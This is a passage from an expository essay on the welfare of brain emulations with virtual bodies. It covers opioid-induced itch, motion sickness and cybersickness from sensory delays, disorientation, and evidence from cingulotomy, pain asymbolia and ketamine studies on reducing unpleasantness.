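Sanjel and colleagues propose a third mechanism, in sensory neurons outside the spinal cord. They found that the mu-opioid receptor can pair with the itch receptor MRGPRX1. When the two are paired, an opioid raises calcium inside the cell instead of having its usual inhibitory effect. Opioids that acted on the pair made mice scratch, and blocking either receptor reduced the scratching.

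This third mechanism may matter most in diseased skin, since mice with an eczema-like condition had more mu-opioid receptors and more beta-endorphin in their sensory neurons. It does not replace the spinal accounts, and Sanjel and colleagues accept that receptors in the central nervous system matter when doctors inject opioids near the spinal cord. They hope that drugs aimed at the pair could prevent itch without weakening pain relief. But they also cite earlier work in which the pair strengthened morphine's pain relief, so separating the two effects may be difficult.

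### Three changes to an itchy mouse

Suppose engineers emulate a mouse with its spinal cord and a patch of irritated virtual skin. As a rough model, the activity of its GRPR neurons while it scratches is

G = max(0, I − N − R)

where I is the excitation from itch fibres, N is the inhibition that nociceptors trigger, and R is the inhibition from everything else, such as touch and signals from the brain. The real circuit is not this simple, but some invented numbers show how the changes differ. If I is 10, N is 5 and R is 3, then G is 2 and scratching brings the itch almost to an end.

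**Omitting all small-fibre input** reduces both I and N to zero, so G is zero. The mouse loses the inhibition that pain provides, but it has no itch signal left to inhibit. *Homeostatic pruning and activity of epidermal nerves are dysregulated in barrier-impaired skin* supports this prediction, reporting that the nerves in the outermost layer of mouse skin, which are mostly small fibres, are necessary for itch. But the mouse would also lose much of its sense of temperature and some of the gentle touch that comforts it when it has company.

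If the software **omits only nociceptor output**, I is still 10 but N is zero, so G rises from 2 to 7. Scratching no longer hurts, so it gives less relief. It might still help a little, because *Identification of VGLUT3-expressing LTMRs-recruited spinal circuits for itch inhibition* reports that activating touch fibres reduces scratching in mice. If the software also simulates skin damage, the mouse could scratch until it has a wound that makes the itch worse.

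Engineers would do this if they followed Sandberg's proposal literally. The effect on itch would depend largely on which neurons they counted as nociceptors. If they include every neuron that has ever made the capsaicin receptor, as MacDonald and colleagues did, they will delete many itch neurons too. A narrower list would prevent less of the mouse's itch.

If a simulated spinal opioid halves the activity of the inhibitory neurons, N and R together fall from 8 to 4 and G rises to 6. If the pairing account is right, the drug could excite the GRPR neurons even in a mouse with healthy skin. Sanjel's mechanism would matter only if the simulated drug also reached the sensory neurons. *Itch induced by peripheral mu opioid receptors is dependent on TRPV1-expressing neurons* likewise attributes itch from opioids acting outside the spinal cord to neurons with the capsaicin receptor.

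Unlike doctors, engineers can choose which cells a simulated drug affects. They could apply its effects to nociceptors and spare the inhibitory and GRPR neurons. An opioid simulated only in the anterior cingulate should not disturb the spinal itch circuit.

### When partial removal is worse than none

Removing only pain is most likely to harm a mouse that was rarely in pain. An uninjured mouse in a safe virtual cage would gain little from losing its nociceptors, but it could itch for hours a day if its skin is irritated or its itch neurons are overactive. A mouse with severe chronic pain might be better off, even if it scratched more.

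Engineers can avoid the trade-off by deleting the projection neurons that carry both sensations to the brain. The 2026 study of GRPR neurons cites evidence that silencing projection neurons also suppresses itch. If engineers want to keep the projection neurons, they could silence the GRPR neurons along with the nociceptors. Deleting GRPR reduced the excess scratching in Lagerström's mice but may not have ended it, so engineers would still need to monitor the emulated mouse's scratching.

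An emulation of the brain alone mostly avoids the problem, because it has no dorsal horn. The face is an exception, since its sensory nerves enter the brainstem directly. Engineers who leave out the pain signals from an emulated mouse's face should leave out the itch signals too.

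## Would a virtual body make an emulation nauseous or disoriented?

A virtual body could make an emulation nauseous even without a stomach or nociceptors. Motion sickness seems to begin when signals from the eyes, inner ears and muscles differ from what the brain expects. A poorly synchronised body could keep producing that mismatch for as long as the emulation ran. Engineers could probably prevent most of this nausea by matching the signals or leaving out the inner ears. Disorientation would be harder to prevent, because missing signals can also cause it.

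### What the brain expects to feel

The leading explanation of motion sickness is sensory conflict theory, which the psychologist James Reason and his colleague J. J. Brand set out in the 1970s. For Reason, the conflict that mattered was between the signals the brain receives and the signals it expects. People often describe it instead as a disagreement between the senses, as when someone reading below deck sees a motionless cabin while their inner ears register the rolling of the ship. *Computational Model of Motion Sickness Describing the Effects of Learning Exogenous Motion* describes Reason's idea that the brain predicts what it should sense next using a "neural store", a memory of which sensations have followed which movements.

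Charles Oman, a researcher at MIT, turned this idea into a mathematical model, which *Beyond sensory conflict* explains. When a woman turns her head, her brain sends a command to her neck muscles and keeps a copy of it. From the copy and an internal model of her body, the brain estimates how her head is moving, and from that estimate it works out what her eyes and inner ears should report. It then compares the two sets of signals and corrects the estimate:

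conflict = signals received − signals expected

new estimate = predicted estimate + K × conflict

K determines how strongly the brain corrects its estimate. Small conflicts are normal and keep the estimate accurate, but large or lasting ones cause sickness. This explains why passengers get carsick more often than drivers, who can predict turns because they are steering.

Jelte Bos and Willem Bles later narrowed the theory to a single conflict, over which way is down. According to *Relationship between Spectral Characteristics of Spontaneous Postural Sway and Motion Sickness Susceptibility*, sickness follows when the vertical direction a person senses differs from the one they expect from past experience. This fits the fact that people can turn in an upright chair without feeling ill but soon vomit if they are also tilted from side to side. But *Validating models of sensory conflict and perception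 for motion sickness prediction* tested three conflict models in 2023, and none reproduced the full range of findings.

Gary Riccio and Thomas Stoffregen proposed a rival theory that people get sick because they cannot keep their bodies stable. Several studies have found that people who sway more are more likely to get sick. But *Moving in a Moving World* points out that people also get sick while sitting or lying down, when they have little balancing to do. Susceptible people also don't always sway more. In *Motion sickness susceptibility modulates the impact of electrical vestibular stimulation*, they stood as steadily as anyone else until the researchers electrically stimulated their inner ears.

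The best evidence for sensory conflict comes from an experiment reported by Discover Magazine. Researchers moved volunteers in the same way each time but varied the electrical stimulation of their inner ears. Stimulation meant to reduce the conflict lowered symptoms by 26%, and stimulation meant to increase it raised them by 56%. Riccio and Stoffregen could reply that the stimulation also affects balance, so the result does not quite refute them. It is still safer to assume that strapping an emulation's virtual body into a chair would not prevent sickness.

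### How often headsets make people sick

Virtual reality headsets are the nearest thing to a test of a virtual body. *Design guidelines for limiting and eliminating virtual reality-induced symptoms and effects* cites an estimate that at least a third of users get cybersickness, which is motion sickness caused by a virtual scene, and that about 5% of those affected have severe symptoms.

Researchers usually measure cybersickness with the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire, one of nine scales that *Cybersickness Evaluation in Immersive Virtual Environments* reviews. Users rate 16 symptoms from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Each symptom counts towards one or two of three subscales, which cover nausea, eye problems and disorientation. Adding the three raw scores and multiplying by 3.74 gives a total between 0 and about 236. *Acceptability, Usability, and Insights Into Cybersickness Levels* reports an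 average of 30.5 for its participants and 28 in a meta-analysis by Saredakis, Szpak and colleagues (2020), *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays*. A score of 28 is only seven or eight raw points out of 63, or a handful of mild symptoms, but individual scores in the newer study ranged from 0 to almost 120.

A headset can also make people very ill in a few minutes. In *Beyond the Lab* (Gottsacker, Bruder and colleagues, 2026), 263 people used their own headsets to go on a virtual fairground ride that sped up every 30 seconds. During the eight-minute ride, 49% rated their sickness at 10 out of 10, typically after about four minutes. The researchers chose the ride because it makes people sick, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. But people who get badly cybersick probably don't buy headsets, so the general public might have got sicker on the same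 ride.

An emulation would presumably inherit its original's susceptibility to motion sickness. In *Slide to Report* (2026), people with a history of motion sickness reached an average peak severity of 1.91, compared with 1.12 for everyone else. Age made no significant difference in that study, but Gottsacker and colleagues, who had a larger sample, found that older people got less sick.

Much cybersickness arises because the user's real body stays still. Someone who walks down a virtual street with a joystick sees the buildings go past while their inner ears sense no movement. An emulation could avoid this problem, because the program supplies both signals and can make them agree.

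### Five degrees out of place

The program could still supply the signals at different times. Suppose an emulated woman turns her head at 100 degrees per second, and the view reaches her eyes 50 milliseconds late:

error = speed × delay = 100°/s × 0.05 s = 5°

While she turns, everything she sees is 5 degrees (about ten times the width of the full moon) from where it should be. When she stops, the room seems to keep sliding for another twentieth of a second.

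A delay of 50 milliseconds is within the typical range for modern headsets, which Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) give as 12 to 60 milliseconds in *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays*. These headsets partly compensate for the delay by predicting where the head will be. Penner and colleagues built a headset with a delay of 2 milliseconds and asked people to catch balls while wearing it. People preferred delays of 2 or 14.3 milliseconds to delays of 23 or 29. At 14.3 milliseconds, the woman's view would be off by 1.4 degrees.

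*Perceived Scene Stability Predicts Presence and Cybersickness* (Kim and Palmisano, 2019) provides more direct evidence about sickness than people's preference for shorter delays does. People nodded in time with a metronome while the delay increased. Longer delays made the scene seem less stable, especially during fast nodding, and the people who found it least stable felt sickest. But in *The Effects of Delayed Visual Feedback on Dynamic Postural Control*, longer delays did not make people sicker, possibly because they moved their heads less. A delay is harmless while the head is still, because the error is the head's speed multiplied by the delay.

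A wider view may also increase sickness, though the evidence is mixed. Movement at the edges of vision gives people a strong sense that they are moving, so designers often narrow the picture while a user travels through a virtual scene. But *Immersive medical training* compared an older headset with a newer one that had a wider view, among other improvements, and found no significant difference in sickness. If width does matter, an emulation with a full human field of view would be at more risk than most headset users.

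Delay matters to an emulation as measured in its own time. If its brain runs ten times faster than a living one, a graphics program that takes 5 milliseconds to draw the room gives it a 50-millisecond delay. But software can also pause the brain until the picture is ready, which no headset can do. Eon's virtual fly exchanges signals with its body every 15 milliseconds. The same interval would leave the woman's view up to 1.5 degrees out of date. Engineers could reduce this error by shortening the interval, but that would take more computing.

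### Nausea without a stomach

Several triggers of nausea lie outside the stomach, even though the feeling seems to come from there. *Sensory signals for nausea* (Hu, Loureiro and Zhang, 2025) describes the main routes. Signals about motion go from the inner ears to the vestibular nuclei in the brainstem. The vagus nerve carries signals about irritants and stretching from the gut to the nucleus of the solitary tract, a brainstem relay for the internal organs. The area postrema, next to this relay, is exposed to the blood and detects toxins and hormones in it.

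The routes to nausea are partly independent. Cutting the branches of the vagus nerve that supply the gut stops animals from becoming nauseous after they swallow copper sulfate or certain bacterial toxins, but does not protect them from motion sickness. An emulation without a gut could therefore still get motion sickness. It could also become nauseous if its program supplied the wrong hormone levels to the area postrema.

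The routes meet again in the parabrachial nucleus, at the CGRP neurons that also respond to pinches and looming discs. Machuca-Márquez, Sánchez-Benito and colleagues (2021), in *Vestibular CCK signaling drives motion-induced malaise*, traced one of these routes there in mice. Mice cannot vomit, so the researchers looked for other signs of sickness. After four one-minute spins, the mice moved and ate less, their body temperature fell by up to 4°C, and they avoided sugar water if they had drunk it before spinning.

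Silencing the excitatory neurons in the vestibular nuclei prevented most of these signs. The researchers then used light to activate a subgroup of these neurons that makes the signalling molecule cholecystokinin (CCK). Mice that had not been spun stopped eating for 35 minutes, became cold and learned to avoid the flavour they had just tasted, so the brain can evidently produce the signs of motion sickness without motion.

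Deleting these CCK neurons from an emulation would be a mistake. Mice whose CCK neurons were silenced moved much less, and after a spin they could not move at all. Blocking a receptor for CCK worked better, preventing both the sluggishness and the flavour avoidance with no obvious side effects except increased appetite. Dimenhydrinate, a common travel-sickness drug, helped only at a dose that also slowed the mice down before they were spun.

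*The Neural Mechanism of Motion Sickness Alleviation by Anticipatory Sound* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes another group of vestibular neurons, which hardly overlaps with the CCK group. Its output to the periaqueductal grey produces abnormal movements such as circling, and its output to the nucleus of the solitary tract contributes to aversion. An emulated mouse that has stopped circling could therefore still feel ill.

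Dedicated neurons respond to toxins. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which destroying one group of neurons in the area postrema stopped mice from avoiding flavours associated with lithium chloride, a gut irritant. Some neurons in this group carry a receptor called GFRAL. *Functional segregation of body-brain signals in the area postrema* (López-Cruz, Figueredo Burgos and colleagues, 2026) reports the first recordings of area postrema neurons in behaving animals. The GFRAL neurons responded within minutes to several substances that cause vomiting in other species.

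These neurons responded about as strongly when hungry mice drank a fat solution, yet the mice showed no distress and drank just as much in later sessions. Engineers therefore could not tell that an emulation was nauseous from this firing alone, just as they could not infer pain from activity in the cingulate cortex alone.

### Ten men in a storm

In the 1960s the US Navy studied a group of deaf men whose inner ears no longer detected motion. According to the National Deaf Life Museum's *Motion Sickness*, one of them offered to have surgery to remove any remaining function, but the Navy refused.

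*Symptomatology Under Storm Conditions in the North Atlantic in Control Subjects* (Kennedy, Graybiel and colleagues, 1965) reports on a voyage that ten such men made with 20 men who had normal hearing and balance. The researchers waited on the island of St Pierre for bad weather, then sailed for Nova Scotia in a small, round-bottomed ship. The waves were about 40 feet high, and the ship rolled by 40 degrees or more. Fifteen of the 20 controls vomited and the other five felt moderately or severely ill, although nine of the controls had seemed highly resistant to motion sickness. Some of the researchers became too sick to take their measurements.

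None of the ten deaf men became seasick, though one reported slight nausea that he later said was in his head and not his stomach. Lacking one sensory input protected them from nausea, but they were still afraid. Kennedy and colleagues describe them as extremely anxious on the first evening, when they secured themselves to chairs and tried to play cards.

People with damaged inner ears provide the best human evidence that engineers could prevent motion sickness by leaving out the inner ears. *Estimating the sensorimotor components of cybersickness* reports that they do not get sick even from watching a rotating scene. They also tend to resist drugs that cause vomiting, according to the review *Motion sickness*. This fits a theory that motion sickness is a false alarm for poisoning, because a toxin can also make the senses disagree.

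But an emulation might not get the same protection. *On labyrinthine function loss, motion sickness immunity, and velocity storage* (Maruta, 2024) reports that people whose vestibular nerves had been surgically cut on both sides could still get sick if they moved their heads while looking at a rotating scene. Deleting the nerve's signals in software may resemble this surgery more than inner-ear disease. The deaf men had also had years to get used to their loss, whereas an emulation would wake up still expecting the signals it had suddenly lost.

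Leaving out the balance signals from one ear would be worse than leaving out both. The vestibular nerves fire steadily even when the head is still, and the brain detects turning by comparing the two sides. A sudden loss on one side therefore feels like spinning and usually causes vomiting. An emulation could have the same experience if a scanning error damaged one nerve or a programmer scaled its signals wrongly.

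Removing both inner ears can impair balance and vision. Nearly all the deaf men's scores on balance tests were in the lowest 1%, and people without working inner ears often see the world bounce as they walk. An emulation that wants to use its body would be better off with accurate signals from two virtual inner ears than with none.

### Delirium, isolation and unreality

In headset studies, "disorientation" mostly means dizziness and vertigo. An emulation could also be disoriented more seriously, not knowing where it was, what was real or whether its body was its own. No one has studied this in emulations, but delirium, sensory deprivation and depersonalisation each resemble part of the problem.

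Delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness that often affects seriously ill people. In 2002 William Breitbart and his colleagues reported on 101 cancer patients who had recovered from it. Just over half remembered the episode, and they rated their distress at an average of 3.2 out of 4. Quiet, sluggish patients were about as distressed as agitated ones, so an emulation's quietness would not show that it was comfortable. Having no memory of the episode would not show this either, because the patients who forgot their delirium may have been just as frightened at the time.

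An emulation might wake up much as these patients did, in a strange place with perceptions that made no sense. But delirium usually results from infection, drugs or organ failure, which disrupt the brain itself. If an emulation had a healthy brain and only its senses were wrong, it could probably think clearly and understand an explanation. Engineers could prepare the original person before the scan and have a familiar voice speak to the emulation as soon as it woke. These steps would help less if a poor scan or missing brain chemistry also disrupted its thinking.

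Sensory deprivation is a closer match for an emulation whose senses are missing. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students to lie on a comfortable bed for as long as they could. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, cardboard cuffs and gloves limited touch, and a steady hum masked other sounds. Few students lasted more than two or three days, although they were paid well. They became restless, had trouble concentrating and began to see things, including a procession of squirrels carrying sacks. Their eyes, ears and skin were still sending signals, but the signals hardly changed. An engineer who fed an emulation constant, neutral values would recreate these conditions.

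Expectations caused some of these effects. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put volunteers in an ordinary room for four hours, but gave some of them a medical interview, a release form and a "panic button". Those volunteers showed more of the supposed symptoms of deprivation than the others. Isolation can also be pleasant. Justin Feinstein later found that an hour in a dark flotation tank reduced anxiety in 50 people with anxiety and stress-related disorders. But they had chosen to float and could get out whenever they liked. An emulation might be unable to end its isolation, and unlike the McGill students it might not even feel a bed beneath it.

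People with depersonalisation feel detached from their own body, thoughts or actions, often as if they were watching themselves from outside. In the related state of derealisation, the world seems dreamlike or artificial. Both can be very distressing, even though people usually know the feeling is false. An emulated person who felt that her hands were not real would be right, so a therapist could not reassure her that the feeling was false. She might accept it more easily than a patient who has no explanation for it, or she might find it more distressing.

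Conflicting sensory signals may be one cause of depersonalisation and derealisation, the feelings that one's self or surroundings are unreal. In 2006 researchers in London reported that people with inner-ear disease had more symptoms of both than healthy people did. Running water into healthy people's ears, which stimulates the balance organs, also brought on some of the symptoms. Timing errors that make an emulation nauseous could therefore also make its body and surroundings feel unreal. But depersonalisation also follows trauma, panic and drug use, so an emulation with accurate senses could still feel detached from its body.

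### Would an emulation get used to it?

Most people adapt to a moving ship within a few days. Sensory conflict theory attributes this to the brain learning from its errors and starting to expect the new signals. *Can Simulator Sickness Be Avoided?* notes that the symptoms eventually disappear even though the signals from the eyes and inner ears still conflict. An emulated woman would probably adapt to a constant delay of 50 milliseconds in the same way if the software let her synapses change, but if they were fixed, the sickness might never fade.

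An emulation could not adapt as well to a delay that varied unpredictably with the computer's load as to a constant one. Predictability also helped mice that Wan and colleagues spun for 40 seconds a day over ten days. A sound played just before each spin began and just before it ended reduced the mice's circling and improved their appetite, but the same sound played at random moments did not. If engineers cannot shorten the delay, they should at least make it constant.

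Adaptation may also be incomplete. By the tenth day, Wan's mice no longer tumbled after a spin, but they still ate less and became cold. Their lasting symptoms are weak evidence that an emulation would stay sick, because a force of five times gravity is far more severe than delayed visuals. We have less reason to expect adaptation to cure disorientation. A woman who has learned to expect delayed visuals may still not know where she is, and in some people depersonalisation lasts for years.

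An emulation could not adapt, as sailors usually do, if staff kept resetting it too soon. Suppose the woman needs three days to get used to her virtual body, but the company restores the same saved copy every morning for 30 days. She would go through the first day of nausea 30 times instead of recovering after three days. She would remember none of the earlier days, so she would report having been ill only since that morning.

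The company could avoid this by letting her adapt once and restoring a copy saved afterwards. But her brain would then expect the delay, and she might get sick again when an engineer removed it. Some travellers have a similar problem when they come ashore. Maruta describes mal de débarquement syndrome, in which people feel for months or years that they are still moving, probably because their brains have failed to readapt to solid ground. It would be kinder to fix the delay before the first copy wakes up.

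## Can the unpleasantness of many states be reduced at once?

Brain surgery, strokes and drugs have all made people mind a sensation less while still noticing it, and some of these changes affected more than pain. Dampening unpleasantness directly is therefore more promising than removing inputs for states such as fear and grief. But nobody has shown that a single intervention can relieve fear, grief, air hunger and nausea. The broadest interventions can also reduce attention, initiative or caution, while a much more precise one, tested in mice, left anxiety unchanged.

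### Cingulotomy for pain

In a cingulotomy, a surgeon passes an electrode into the brain through a small hole in the skull and heats the tip, now usually to about 80°C for a minute or more. The heat destroys a small part of the anterior cingulate or of the cingulum, the bundle of fibres beneath it, normally on both sides. Surgeons first used the operation in 1948 for psychiatric illness, and later for pain that nothing else relieved.

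*The cingulum* (Kollenburg, Arnts and colleagues, 2024) reviews 24 studies of cingulotomy for pain. In one of the earliest, published by Foltz and White in 1962, four of the six cancer patients had good or excellent relief after a month, as did six of the ten patients with other chronic pain after three months. Patients described their pain as "not particularly bothersome", which suggests that they still felt it but minded it less.

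Kollenburg and colleagues also pooled the studies that had usable follow-up. They counted a patient as a responder if pain scores or painkiller use fell by at least 30%, or if the result was rated good or excellent in an older study.

| Time after surgery | Responders with cancer pain | Responders with other chronic pain |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 63 of 99 (64%) | 27 of 53 (51%) |
| 3 to 6 months | 15 of 35 (43%) | 28 of 53 (53%) |
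| 12 months or more | 9 of 11 (82%) | 90 of 118 (76%) |

The apparent improvement in relief after a year is probably misleading, because each row combines different studies. The figure of nine out of 11 cancer patients in the last row matches a single later series by Foltz and White. Several teams that followed the same people over time saw relief fade. In one group with cancer pain, 20 of 22 had relief immediately, 16 of 19 after a month and seven of 12 after three months. In 24 people with other kinds of pain, the median score fell from 8 to 3 in the first month but had risen to 5 at the last check, typically more than four years after surgery. *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain* cites an earlier review of 224 patients, in which 67% had significant relief after the operation, compared with 56% of the 156 followed for at least three months.

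These studies are mostly case series and chart reviews, with no placebo operation for comparison. People who agree to brain surgery after everything else has failed may expect a lot from it, which could account for some of the early relief. Expectation is less likely to explain relief that lasted for years.

Deep brain stimulation of the same region is more like a software change, because doctors can switch it off. It helped ten of 17 people at six months and eight of 14 after a year or more, and they too called their pain less bothersome. But in the largest series, five of eight had relief after one year and only two of eight after three. Kollenburg and colleagues suggest that the brain adapts to the current. If so, an emulation whose synapses can change might slowly adapt to affective dampening too.

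### What cingulotomy changes besides pain

Ronald Cohen and colleagues looked for side effects of cingulotomy more carefully than most surgeons had. They tested 12 people before and after the operation, which was done for chronic pain, and published their main results in 1999. After a year, eight had modest relief. The patients' attention was slightly worse than that of other people with chronic pain, but their initiative had declined more. They did worst on tasks that required them to come up with their own responses. They also reported less tension and anger.

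Among 420 patients, Kollenburg and colleagues counted only five with impaired attention and eight who became temporarily slow or inactive. Those numbers are probably too low, since mild problems are easy to miss without testing. At least 29 patients had a "change in affect", but the original reports often did not say whether the change was welcome.

The loss of attention may be part of how the operation relieves pain. By one account, patients can no longer fixate on their pain, so they are easily distracted from it and gradually get used to it. If so, engineers could not copy the relief without copying some of the inattention. Other researchers think the lesion quietens an overactive cingulate, or cuts the fibres that convey the unpleasantness of pain. If engineers could reproduce either effect precisely enough, they might leave attention intact.

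The psychiatric results are the best evidence that cingulotomy relieves other kinds of suffering. Darin Dougherty and colleagues (2002) followed 44 people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for an average of nearly three years, and found that 32% responded and another 14% improved partially. Donald Shields and colleagues (2008) followed 33 people with severe depression, some of whom had further operations. About a third responded, and two-fifths improved partially.

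Cingulotomy may work differently on depression and obsessions than on pain. Pain often eases within a month, while obsessive-compulsive disorder takes more than six months to improve, perhaps because the brain has to reorganise. An emulation with fixed synapses might never get the slower benefit. The best place for the lesion may also differ. According to Kollenburg and colleagues, research on repeat operations for depression suggests that extending the lesion forwards helps more than simply enlarging it.

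### People who feel pain but do not react to it

A stroke or other brain injury rarely leaves people able to recognise pain but apparently indifferent to it, a condition called pain asymbolia. In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp from blunt all over her body but hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. She also injured herself. *Pain asymbolia* credits Schilder with 11 cases between 1928 and 1930, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the total reported so far at about 30.

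Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six more patients in 1988, all with damage to the insula. They could identify a stimulus as painful, but they did not pull away from it or react with normal emotion, wherever on the body it was applied. *Pain suffering and the self* recounts that they also failed to react to threatening gestures, and that five of them ignored spoken threats. They did not seem worried about any of this, and they did not learn to protect themselves.

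The reports are weak evidence that a single injury blunted both pain and fear, the effect engineers would want from affective dampening. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that Berthier's team tested the patients soon after their strokes, that the damage often spread well beyond the insula, and that nobody has replicated the finding. Someone who has just had a stroke may also ignore a threat because they are confused or do not understand it. Other people with insular damage have become more sensitive to pain.

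The patient in that paper's title had extensive damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides of his brain, yet he was still emotionally aware of pain. His case is even harder to reconcile with a single centre for unpleasantness. His brain may have reorganised after the injury, or the surviving tissue may have been enough to sustain this awareness. An engineer who silenced all three regions in an emulation could not assume that it had stopped minding pain.

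### Grahek and Klein on asymbolia

The philosopher Nikola Grahek argued in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* that pain normally combines a sensation with unpleasantness and an urge to act, and that people with asymbolia have only the sensation, which he called feeling pain without being in pain. This fits the neurologist Norman Geschwind's suggestion that damage near the posterior insula cuts the connection between the somatosensory cortex and the amygdala. The patient can still identify the stimulus, but it no longer has emotional force.

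Colin Klein thinks these patients have lost something more general than the unpleasantness of pain. He regards pain as a command to protect the body, and he thinks the command doesn't motivate these patients because they no longer care about their bodies. His best evidence is that Berthier's patients ignored threats, since someone who had lost only the unpleasantness of pain should still be frightened by a fist coming towards their face.

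Grahek's supporters could reply that a large lesion may disconnect sight and hearing, as well as touch, from the amygdala. Klein's explanation is simpler, since it explains both the missing pain reactions and the missing fear by one deficit. But it depends more on Berthier's unreplicated report. If the patients ignored threats because they were confused, Klein loses his main reason for thinking that their indifference was general.

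If Grahek is right, engineers might remove the unpleasantness of an emulated woman's pain and still have to deal separately with her fear and thirst. If Klein is right, making her stop caring about her body might reduce her distress at injury, threats, hunger and lack of air all at once. It might not relieve her grief, since she could still miss her husband.

Doctors could begin to test this by asking people with asymbolia to hold their breath for as long as they comfortably can. If Klein is right, these patients should find the growing urge to breathe easier to ignore than other people do. Reports of such a test are hard to find.

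### Silencing the neurons that make pain unpleasant

Animal experiments can be far more selective than a lesion or a stroke. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) used miniature microscopes to record the activity of neurons in the basolateral amygdala of mice. About 24% of the active neurons responded to painful heat, cold or pinpricks. Some of these also responded to other unpleasant things, such as a bitter taste, a loud noise or a puff of air in the face. About 6% of the recorded neurons responded only to painful stimuli.

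The researchers then pricked the paws of other mice and used a genetic technique to mark the neurons that became active, so that a drug could later silence them. With the neurons silenced, the mice still noticed painful stimuli and withdrew their paws as usual. But they spent less time attending to the paw or trying to escape. On a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, they visited the ends more often and stayed there longer.

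The technique also worked for chronic pain. After a nerve injury, even a light touch activated many of the pain neurons. Silencing the neurons that responded to touch did not change how sensitive the injured paw's reflexes were, but it made the mice almost indifferent to a cold floor they would otherwise have avoided.

The relief did not extend to anxiety. Silencing the pain neurons did not change how often the mice entered the exposed arms of a raised maze or how long they stayed there. The mice also still preferred sugar water, so they had not become generally apathetic. This selectivity is promising for relieving pain with few side effects, but discouraging for relieving all unpleasant states at once. Some of the silenced neurons also respond to noise and bitter tastes, so the mice may have minded those less too, but the researchers did not test this.

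Reducing anxiety caused by pain may require a separate target. *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions*, published in July 2026, reports two groups of neurons in the thalamus of mice with severe facial pain. One group contributes to the pain and the other to the anxiety. The anxiety neurons become active later and excite the parabrachial nucleus, which excites them in turn. This loop may sustain the distress.

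Corder and other researchers have since used gene therapy to mimic the effect of morphine in the cingulate cortex of mice. Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy ‘switch’ may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026) describes a switch that relieves pain without affecting normal sensation or triggering the brain's reward pathways. It uses DNA sequences based on the mu-opioid receptor gene, so it works mainly in cells that express that gene. The announcement gives no figures for the size of the effect.

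An engineer could imitate the gene therapy with a map of which cingulate cells use the receptor gene. The philosopher Adam Shriver has proposed a similar genetic change for livestock. But the gene therapy is more precise than morphine partly because it has fewer effects. Morphine acts throughout the brain and calms isolated puppies as well as relieving pain. Penn Medicine mentions no effect of the gene therapy on separation distress, fear or breathlessness.

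### Making an unpleasant state fade faster

Another approach is to shorten the brain's response to an unpleasant event, whichever neurons produce it. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, Kauvar, Richman, Liu and colleagues (2025) blew brief puffs of air at the eyes of people and mice. Both blinked within a fifth of a second, then kept their eyes partly closed for longer. The people called the puffs unpleasant, and a series of puffs made the mice seek a reward less.

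Four volunteers received 40 puffs of air to the eye while on a low dose of ketamine and another 40 while on a placebo, on different days. With ketamine they still blinked and knew the puffs were happening, but their eyes did not stay closed as much. One said the puffs felt more entertaining than unpleasant. Mice given ketamine or a related drug, phencyclidine, reacted similarly. A stronger mixture that fully anaesthetised the mice also stopped them from blinking.

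Electrodes inside the brain showed a similar pattern in both species. A fast signal spread widely after each puff, followed by slower activity that lingered in some networks. Ketamine left the fast signal largely intact but made the slow activity fade sooner. Kauvar and colleagues describe the slow part with a simple model, in which activity decays at a rate set by a time constant τ:

x(t) = x<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−t/τ</sup>

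If each puff adds one unit of activity and the next arrives after T seconds, the peaks build up towards

x<sub>peak</sub> = 1 / (1 − e<sup>−T/τ</sup>)

Suppose the puffs are two seconds apart. With a time constant of four seconds, activity builds up to about 2.5 units. If a drug cuts the time constant to one second, the peak is only about 1.2 units, because most of the activity from one puff fades before the next. These numbers are invented, but the mice behaved as the model predicts. Their eyes closed further with each puff in a series, and ketamine stopped the build-up.

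The lasting activity resembles the insular signal that outlasted the looming discs in Han's experiments. In principle, a shorter time constant, τ, could also weaken states with a continuous cause. Under a steady input, activity in the model settles at a level proportional to τ, so quartering τ would also quarter the lasting response to air hunger. No one has tested this, and the fast signals that ketamine spares might be enough to make suffocation terrible.

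The human recordings do not show how often ketamine works, because they were analysed only for people in whom it did. Sixteen people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, took part in the eye-puff test. The researchers analysed the brain activity of only seven, selected because their eyes stayed closed less during ketamine and this effect wore off afterwards. They had good reasons for this selection, because other medicines can weaken ketamine and people can get used to the puffs.

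The Transmitter's *Eye puffs prompt separable sensory, affective brain responses in mice, people* (2025) reports that several outside researchers doubted whether the lasting state was an emotion. Ralph Adolphs, a neuroscientist at Caltech, wanted to know whether unpleasant pictures, sounds or smells would produce the same pattern. Karl Deisseroth, who led the study, replied that the participants themselves had described an emotional response. Their reports do matter, and if the puffs felt bad to an emulation, that would be enough reason for concern, whether or not the state was an emotion. Adolphs's question is more important here, because an intervention tested only on eye puffs may not relieve other unpleasant states.

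Ketamine may also affect much more than unpleasantness. In mice it shortened the brain's response to a neutral sound, so it could shorten pleasant or useful states too. One participant said the puff was happening to him but "I wasn't really there paying attention to it", which sounds as much like detachment as relief. An emulated woman who already feels that her virtual hands aren't real might not want more detachment.

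### Is there a common code for unpleasantness?

If the brain represented every kind of unpleasantness with the same signal, engineers could look for that signal and turn it down. In *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, Čeko, Kragel and colleagues (2022) scanned 55 people during painful pressure, painful heat, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures. After each stimulus, participants rated how much they wanted to avoid it in future. The researchers trained a computer to find one pattern of brain activity that predicted the ratings for all four types of stimulus, and a separate pattern for each type.

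The table gives the average correlation between the ratings and the predictions, and the share of the variation in the ratings that each pattern explained.

| Experience | Correlation, common pattern | Correlation, specific pattern | Explained only by common pattern | Explained only by specific pattern | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful pressure | 0.43 | 0.25 | 33% | 34% | 10% |
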